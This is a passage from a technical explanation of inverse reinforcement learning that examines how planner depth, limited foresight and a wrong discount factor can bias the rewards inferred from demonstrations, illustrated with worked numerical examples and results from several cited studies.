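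In a synthetic test, the experimenter can check whether a change brought the inferred reward closer to the true one. With human demonstrations, a better fit is weak evidence that the change helped, for the reason Armstrong and Mindermann give, so the experimenter needs information from outside the demonstrations. The experimenter could ask the driver whether she knew about the closure, or pay her to reach a stated destination and see which behaviour model recovers that destination.

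Benac and colleagues offer another way to test a single assumption. They look for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions appear optimal. If a small and believable change is enough, missing information is a plausible explanation. If a large change is needed, the problem is more likely to be elsewhere.

Changing one assumption at a time can still mislead. If two assumptions are false, correcting either one alone may not help, so if four single changes all fail, the six pairs are worth testing. Either correction alone may also be enough to hide the other error. Suppose a driver never uses a bridge, both because she plans only a few turns ahead and because she believes it is closed. An algorithm that assumes neither will infer that she dislikes bridges. Correcting either assumption removes the false dislike, so the experimenter may attribute the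 whole error to whichever one they correct first. A trip on which the bridge is only one turn away would distinguish the two explanations, because a short-sighted driver who knew the bridge was open would take it.

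## What a drifting reward implies

If a stronger planner changes the inferred reward by more than the noise floor, the earlier reward depended on the weaker planner, and an experimenter shouldn't rely on that reward. But the new reward isn't necessarily closer to the truth. A stronger planner follows the behaviour model more closely, which helps only if the behaviour model is roughly right.

| As the planner gets stronger, the reward | Likely cause | Check |
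|---|---|---|
| converges towards the truth | The weak planner was the main problem | Predict new choices at other distances and stakes |
| converges away from the truth | The demonstrator plans less well than the model assumes | Bring distant rewards within her reach |
| improves, then gets worse | Scarce demonstrations, or a demonstrator with limited foresight | Add demonstrations |
| never settles | Diverging values, two rewards that fit equally well, or planners that are all too weak | Hold the reward fixed and see whether the planner's values converge |

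With a human demonstrator, the experimenter sees that the reward converges but not whether it converges to the right place.

### Convergence away from the truth

Suppose a demonstrator can take a reward of 1 that is one step away or a reward of 10 that is five steps away. Taking either one ends the task, and the discount factor is $\gamma=0.9$. The far reward is worth $0.9^4\times10=6.56$, so a demonstrator with full foresight would take it. This demonstrator looks only two steps ahead, so it doesn't see the far reward and takes the near one.

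The algorithm is given the near reward, 1, and has to infer the far reward $R$. It assumes that the demonstrator always makes the best choice. With an exact planner, her choice of the near reward implies that 1 is greater than $0.656R$, so $R$ must be below 1.52. A two-step planner leaves $R$ out of its calculation and predicts the same choice whatever $R$ is, so the algorithm can't infer anything about $R$ from her choice.

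If the prior for $R$ is uniform between 0 and 20, planners of depth 1 to 4 leave it unchanged. Planners of depth 5 or more narrow the range to between 0 and 1.52, which excludes the true value of 10, so more compute makes the inference confidently wrong. An ablation at depths 2, 4, 8 and 16 would show no change from 2 to 4, a large jump from 4 to 8, and no change from 8 to 16. The experimenter could easily take the results at depths 8 and 16 as correct.

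Allowing for noise doesn't help much. Under the Boltzmann model with $\beta=1$, someone with full foresight and a far reward of 10 would take the near reward only 0.4% of the time. If the far reward were 1.52, that would rise to 50%. After she takes the near reward three times, the algorithm assigns a far reward of 1.52 about two million times the likelihood of the true value of 10.

Suppose a second demonstrator has full foresight, and her far reward really is worth only 1. She also takes the near reward, so inference with any given planner gives the same result for her as for the short-sighted demonstrator. No measure of drift can distinguish the two cases, because the drift is identical even though it is towards the true reward only in the second.

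To distinguish them, the experimenter needs choices that the two demonstrators would make differently. The experimenter should move the far reward to two steps away, then raise the near reward to 5. After the first change, the short-sighted demonstrator sees the far reward and takes it, so the exact planner infers that $0.9R>1$, or $R>1.11$. Combined with her first choice, this puts $R$ between 1.11 and 1.52, which fits both choices perfectly but is wrong. After the second change, she still takes the far reward, which implies that $R$ is above 5.56. No reward fits all her choices under the assumption of full foresight, so the algorithm has to attribute some of them to noise, and the likelihood falls.

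The same test can support an inferred reward that has converged towards the truth. The second demonstrator would take the near reward of 5, as her inferred reward predicts. In the corridor, deeper planning improved the inferred reward because the demonstrator did plan all the way to the goal.

### Short foresight and heavy discounting

A demonstrator with full foresight but a discount factor of 0.5 would also ignore the far reward, because $0.5^4\times10$ is only 0.625. Cutting the near reward to 0.5 would distinguish her from the short-sighted demonstrator, because she would then choose the far reward, while the short-sighted demonstrator would take the near one however small it is. Kim and colleagues prove more generally that no discount factor can reproduce a cut-off horizon, because $\gamma^k$ gets smaller with distance but never reaches zero.

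The discount factor, like the horizon, can be part of the behaviour model, so varying it may change more than planner strength. Lowering it does reduce the number of sweeps value iteration needs. But if a demonstrator discounts at 0.99, running the inference at 0.9 assumes the wrong discount factor for her. The inferred reward may then drift because the assumption became more or less accurate, even if the planner solves every version of the problem exactly.

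A wrong discount factor can be hard to notice. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, analyse the maximum causal entropy model with a reward that depends only on the state. They show that with the wrong discount factor, either no reward reproduces the demonstrator's policy, or exactly one does (up to a constant), and it may not be the true one. In the second case, the fit is perfect, so the algorithm has no basis for choosing another reward.

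Observing several people can help separate the reward from the discount factor. Yao and colleagues assume that the demonstrators share a reward but have different discount factors. For example, doctors might agree on what is good for a patient but differ in how quickly they take the patient off a ventilator. In their experiments with more than two demonstrators, only a small set of discount factors allowed any reward to reproduce everyone's policy, so the data were usually enough to identify both the reward and the discount factors. But the method depends on the reward being shared. If the doctors want different things, the algorithm may attribute their disagreement to different discount factors.

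### Inferring foresight along with the reward

If the demonstrator's foresight is unknown, the algorithm can infer it instead of assuming it. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, give each decision a planning budget $b$, such as a number of steps of search. The algorithm learns how often each person uses each budget and sums over the possibilities. The log-likelihood of an action is

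$$\log\sum_b p(b\mid\eta)\,\pi(a\mid s;R,b),$$

where $\eta$ describes the person's typical budgets. The sum is cheap for any planner that improves its answer step by step, because searching to depth 20 produces the answers for depths 1 to 19 along the way.

In the example with the two rewards, this prevents the confident error. Suppose budgets of one to five steps are equally likely beforehand, and $R$ is again uniform between 0 and 20. Four of the budgets explain the choice whatever $R$ is, and the fifth requires $R$ to be below 1.52. After one observation, the probability that $R$ is above 1.52 is still 91%. This answer depends heavily on the prior for the budgets, so the experimenter needs to observe more choices to find $R$.

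Jacob and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents in mazes with five exits, each with an unknown reward. The agents searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead, and the algorithm knew the rule they used to value the positions where their search stopped.

| Model of the agents | Next actions predicted |
|---|---|
| No search | 5% |
| 20 steps of search for everyone | 16% |
| Optimal plans with Boltzmann noise | 20% |
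| Inferred budgets | 44% |

The method recovered the agents' budgets almost perfectly. The Boltzmann model inferred roughly the same noise level for all the agents, so it missed their differences. Modeling every agent with the deepest search worked less well than inferring their budgets, which shows that a stronger planner does not make up for a wrong assumption about the demonstrator.

The experiment is less informative about the rewards, because Jacob and colleagues report no distance between the inferred and true rewards. They suggest that the remaining prediction errors come entirely from errors in the inferred rewards, but the agents chose each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q}$, so even the true parameters would not predict every action. Oddly, the first three models did worse than the 25% expected from guessing among four directions, and the wrong search depth alone doesn't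 obviously explain this.

Kim and colleagues do compare rewards, and they find that prediction can improve a lot while the reward barely changes. Their method trains several planners with different depths and one shared reward, then learns which depth best fits each situation. The table compares its rewards with those of standard adversarial IRL, which plans over the full horizon. The table shows the correlation between rewards from different training runs, averaged across participants.

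| Rewards compared | Pedestrian task | Highway task |
|---|---|---|
| Limited foresight and standard method | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Two runs with limited foresight | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Two runs of the standard method | 0.84–0.85 | 0.83 |

On the highway, the two methods disagreed about as much as two runs of the same method. In the pedestrian task, they may have disagreed slightly more than that. But the share of actions predicted correctly rose by about nine or ten percentage points in both tasks. Most of the gain therefore came from a better description of how people plan.

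It would be a mistake to conclude that foresight hardly affects inferred rewards in general. Three features of the method tend to keep the reward stable:

- It finishes learning the reward before it infers the depths. While learning the reward, it gives all the depths equal weight.
- Each planner has a learned estimate of the value beyond its horizon. If that estimate were exact, the depth would make no difference on average. The two-step demonstrator in the example has no such estimate, so she ignores the far reward completely.
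- The planners' training also includes the task's real rewards and penalties for how an episode ends, so the learned reward doesn't have to supply them.

Kim and colleagues don't treat the inferred reward as the true one. Both methods also predicted fewer actions correctly than an imitation method that learns no reward, which got 68.9% right in the pedestrian task and 79.4% on the highway. To test the inferred foresight, they suggest changing a person's actual foresight experimentally, for example by putting the same person under time pressure. If the inferred foresight then falls and the inferred reward stays the same, the model is probably separating foresight from reward correctly.

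### When an intermediate horizon works best

The best-known example of improvement followed by decline is in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*. A horizon of 10 steps gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than full maximum-entropy planning. The accuracy differences are small, except at the shortest horizon. The table gives the share of trips whose predicted route exactly matched the one taken, using the most detailed reward model.

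| Horizon | Driving | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.8% | 52.2% |
| 1 | 49.9% | 55.5% |
| Intermediate | 50.3% | 55.6% |
| Unlimited | 50.1% | 54.9% |

Barnes and colleagues call differences significant if the p-value is below 0.122, which is looser than the usual 0.05.

Unlike the search depth in the two-step example, this horizon doesn't limit how much of the trip the planner takes into account. Even with a horizon of 0, the planner accounts for the whole trip, because beyond the horizon it still follows the best route to the destination. Raising the horizon from 10 to infinity only extends the assumption of random choice to the rest of the trip.

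Barnes and colleagues hypothesize that the decline beyond 10 steps occurs because people approximate the distant part of a trip, but training problems could also explain it. They report that maximum-entropy planning sometimes failed to converge, with large spikes in the loss, and prove that finite horizons don't have this problem. They managed the instability with careful starting values, learning rates and stopping conditions, but it may still have left the unlimited-horizon version with a slightly worse reward.

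One strength of the comparison is that it tests every reward with the same planner, which finds the highest-reward route. But a reward can produce accurate routes without capturing what drivers want. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. The algorithm learned a large positive reward for the gated stretch. That reward cancelled the error and produced the right route, but it doesn't mean that drivers like the gate.

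Scarce data can also make an intermediate horizon best. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* analyses a demonstrator who is optimal for a true reward $R_0$ and discount factor $\gamma_0$. The algorithm sees $N$ of her state-action pairs and uses a discount factor $\hat\gamma\le\gamma_0$ to infer a reward $\hat R$ and to plan with it. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the value lost in any state is at most

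$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\hat\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{|S|\,|\Pi_{\hat\gamma}|}{\delta}}\;+\;\frac{\gamma_0-\hat\gamma}{(1-\gamma_0)(1-\hat\gamma)}R_{\max}.$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of states and $|\Pi_{\hat\gamma}|$ is the number of policies that can be optimal at discount factor $\hat\gamma$. The first term comes from inferring the reward from limited data. It grows with $\hat\gamma$ and shrinks with more demonstrations. The second term is the loss from planning with the wrong discount factor, and it falls to zero as $\hat\gamma$ approaches $\gamma_0$. The sum can therefore be smallest at a $\hat\gamma$ between 0 and $\gamma_0$.

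A longer horizon can cause overfitting because each reward affects behaviour in more places. Suppose the algorithm has seen the demonstrator in only a few squares of an open 10-by-10 grid and puts a goal in the wrong square near the middle. A planner that looks 2 steps ahead is affected only in the 12 squares within reach of that goal, but one that looks 10 steps ahead may head for it from any of the other 99. The proof uses a similar argument, based on the number of policies that can be optimal. That number is 1 at $\hat\gamma=0$ and can only grow as $\hat\gamma$ rises. In an example with 100 states and 5 actions, it reaches at least $4\times10^{61}$.

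This count requires all the candidate rewards to agree on which action is immediately best in each state. Without that restriction, any policy would be optimal for some reward even at $\hat\gamma=0$, much as a flexible reward let a one-step planner reproduce the corridor demonstrator's choices. So a short horizon reliably protects against overfitting only if the reward is also restricted.

The bound explains the direction of the two effects, but it can't be used to choose a horizon. With $\gamma_0=0.99$, no policy can lose more than $100R_{\max}$, and at $\hat\gamma=0.9$ the second term alone is already $90R_{\max}$. The experiments are better evidence. They use two IRL algorithms on four kinds of task, with a true discount factor of 0.99 and 10 random environments of each kind:

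- a 10-by-10 grid with four goals;
- a 15-by-15 grid with six goals;
- a grid of objects, with a reward that is linear in the features of nearby objects;
- the same kind of grid with a nonlinear reward.

An error is a state in which the resulting policy chooses a different action from the demonstrator's. In all four tasks and for both algorithms, the best discount factor was below 0.99. The search guaranteed this by including only values below 0.99, but a separate comparison showed that 0.99 itself gave more errors. When data were limited, errors usually fell to a minimum as the discount factor rose, then increased sharply. Choosing the discount factor that best predicted a held-out 20% of the demonstrations worked almost as well as choosing it with knowledge of the correct action in every state.

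These demonstrators were optimal, so limited foresight can't explain the decline. However, the experiments used the same discount factor to infer the reward and to plan with it. The number of wrong actions therefore reflects both steps and doesn't measure how accurate the inferred reward was. Planning with every inferred reward at a discount factor of 0.99 would separate the two.

Adding demonstrations helps to distinguish overfitting from limited foresight. If the demonstrator plans far ahead and the data were too scarce, the decline at long horizons should shrink as data accumulate. If she looks only 10 steps ahead, the best horizon should settle near 10. The experimenter should compare several amounts of data. In these experiments, the best discount factor was high with very little data, fell with a moderate amount, and rose again with more, so comparing only two amounts could easily have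 suggested the opposite trend. A long horizon helps when there is very little data because it extends the few observed actions to nearby states.

### Small planning errors and large reward errors

The inferred reward can drift a long way even when the weak planner makes only small errors in predicting behaviour. Suppose a demonstrator with full foresight chooses between the near reward of 1 and the far reward by the Boltzmann rule with $\beta=1$. If she takes the far one 99.9% of the time, it must be worth 12.1. If she takes it 99.99% of the time, it must be worth 15.6. A prediction error of less than a tenth of a percentage point can therefore change the inferred reward by 3.5.

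Hong and colleagues prove a much more extreme result for continuous actions, such as steering angles. For any set of demonstrations and any assumed model, they construct a demonstrator whose policy is as close to the model's as one likes for every state and every reward. Yet the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half the largest squared distance possible. The demonstrator departs from the assumed model only if the true reward is the one the construction has chosen, in which case she strongly favours actions in tiny intervals around the observed ones.

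Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the construction is very artificial. The intervals can be so narrow that the demonstrator would almost never choose an action inside one, even though those actions count as her most likely ones in the theorem.

They also give conditions under which the policy error limits the reward error. Let $\theta^*$ be the true reward parameters and $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones, and let $D$ be the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the real policy to the assumed one under the true reward. This divergence is the average log-likelihood per decision that one loses by predicting with the assumed policy. Their bound is

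$$E\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\,D.$$

It requires that the data would identify a unique $\theta^*$ if the model of the demonstrator were correct. It also requires strong log-concavity, meaning that the log-likelihood curves downwards everywhere as the reward parameters change, with curvature of at least $c$.

With unlimited data, the proof is short. Let $L(\theta)$ be the average negative log-likelihood under the assumed model.

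1. $L$ has its minimum at $\tilde\theta$ and a curvature of at least $c$, so $\tfrac{c}{2}\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\le L(\theta^*)-L(\tilde\theta)$.
2. $L(\theta^*)$ exceeds the score of a perfect model by exactly $D$.
3. $L(\tilde\theta)$ can't be lower than the score of a perfect model, so the difference in step 1 is at most $D$.

Hong and colleagues derived this result for false models of people, but it also applies to a weak planner if the demonstrator follows the behaviour model exactly. The assumed policy then comes from the weak planner and the real one from the exact planner. In the example with the far reward, $2/c$ is about 19 when the demonstrator is evenly split between the two rewards, and about 4,650 when she takes the far one 99.9% of the time. Demonstrations in which she is nearly indifferent therefore make the inferred reward much less sensitive to planning errors.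 Collecting a few may reduce the drift with less effort than extra search.

Their experiments include a larger version of the choice between a near and a far reward. On an 8-by-4 grid, the demonstrator can stop at a waypoint worth 1 or continue past dangerous squares to a goal worth 3. Demonstrators whose discount factor is too low prefer the waypoint, but the algorithm assumes their discount factor is correct. Small differences between the demonstrator's actual policy and the assumed one led to small errors in the inferred value of the goal, and the error grew less than proportionally as the difference increased. The pattern was similar in a lunar landing game, including with a policy trained to imitate ten human players.

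These results are encouraging, but the algorithm had only one number to infer. On the grid it searched only between 1 and 4, so its estimate could never be off by more than 2. With a single unknown, there is also no way to add the large shaping terms that Skalse and Abate use to show that a slightly wrong discount factor can be disastrous. An algorithm that infers a separate reward for every state has much more room for error.

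### A reward that never settles

Sometimes the inferred reward keeps changing however strong the planner becomes. The experimenter should first check that the changes exceed the noise floor and that her distance measure ignores shaping and scale, because an optimiser can move between equivalent rewards indefinitely.

The planner's values may be diverging. In the maximum-entropy model without discounting, a route's weight is the exponential of its total reward, and routes can include loops. Suppose a driver can go round either of two blocks as often as she likes, with a reward of −0.5 each time. The routes with $n$ loops have a total weight proportional to $(2e^{-0.5})^n=1.21^n$, which grows without limit, so every extra sweep of planning raises the values. If the reward is −0.7 per loop, the factor is 0.993 and the sum converges, although slowly. Barnes and colleagues also report convergence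 problems, which tended to appear when rewards came close to zero. One can check for divergence by holding the candidate reward fixed and seeing whether the values settle as the number of sweeps rises. If they don't, the behaviour model needs discounting or a limit on how close rewards can come to zero.

Two very different rewards may also fit almost equally well. Hong and colleagues give a small example that violates log-concavity, a grid in which going up leads to two routes worth $\theta$ and $10-\theta$, so its value is the larger of the two. If the best alternative is worth 6 and the demonstrator goes up, then $\theta=0$ and $\theta=10$ explain her choice equally well. If the planner undervalues one route by 0.01, the algorithm will choose the extreme at which the other route is worth 10. The inferred reward can therefore jump between 0 and 10 as the planner improves, even though its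 errors are tiny. Running the outer optimiser from several starting points at each planner strength will reveal both peaks. If their likelihoods are nearly equal, the experimenter should report both rewards and look for a demonstration that separates them, such as one with only one route open.

Finally, the deepest planner tested may still be too shallow. If a town has possible destinations 3, 7, 15 and 40 moves away, and the planners search to depths of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the inferred reward can change with almost every increase in depth, and even the deepest planner misses the last destination. Before choosing the depths, the experimenter can list the places the demonstrator might want to reach and measure how far away they are. This tells her how deep the strongest planner has to search before a lack of convergence is informative.
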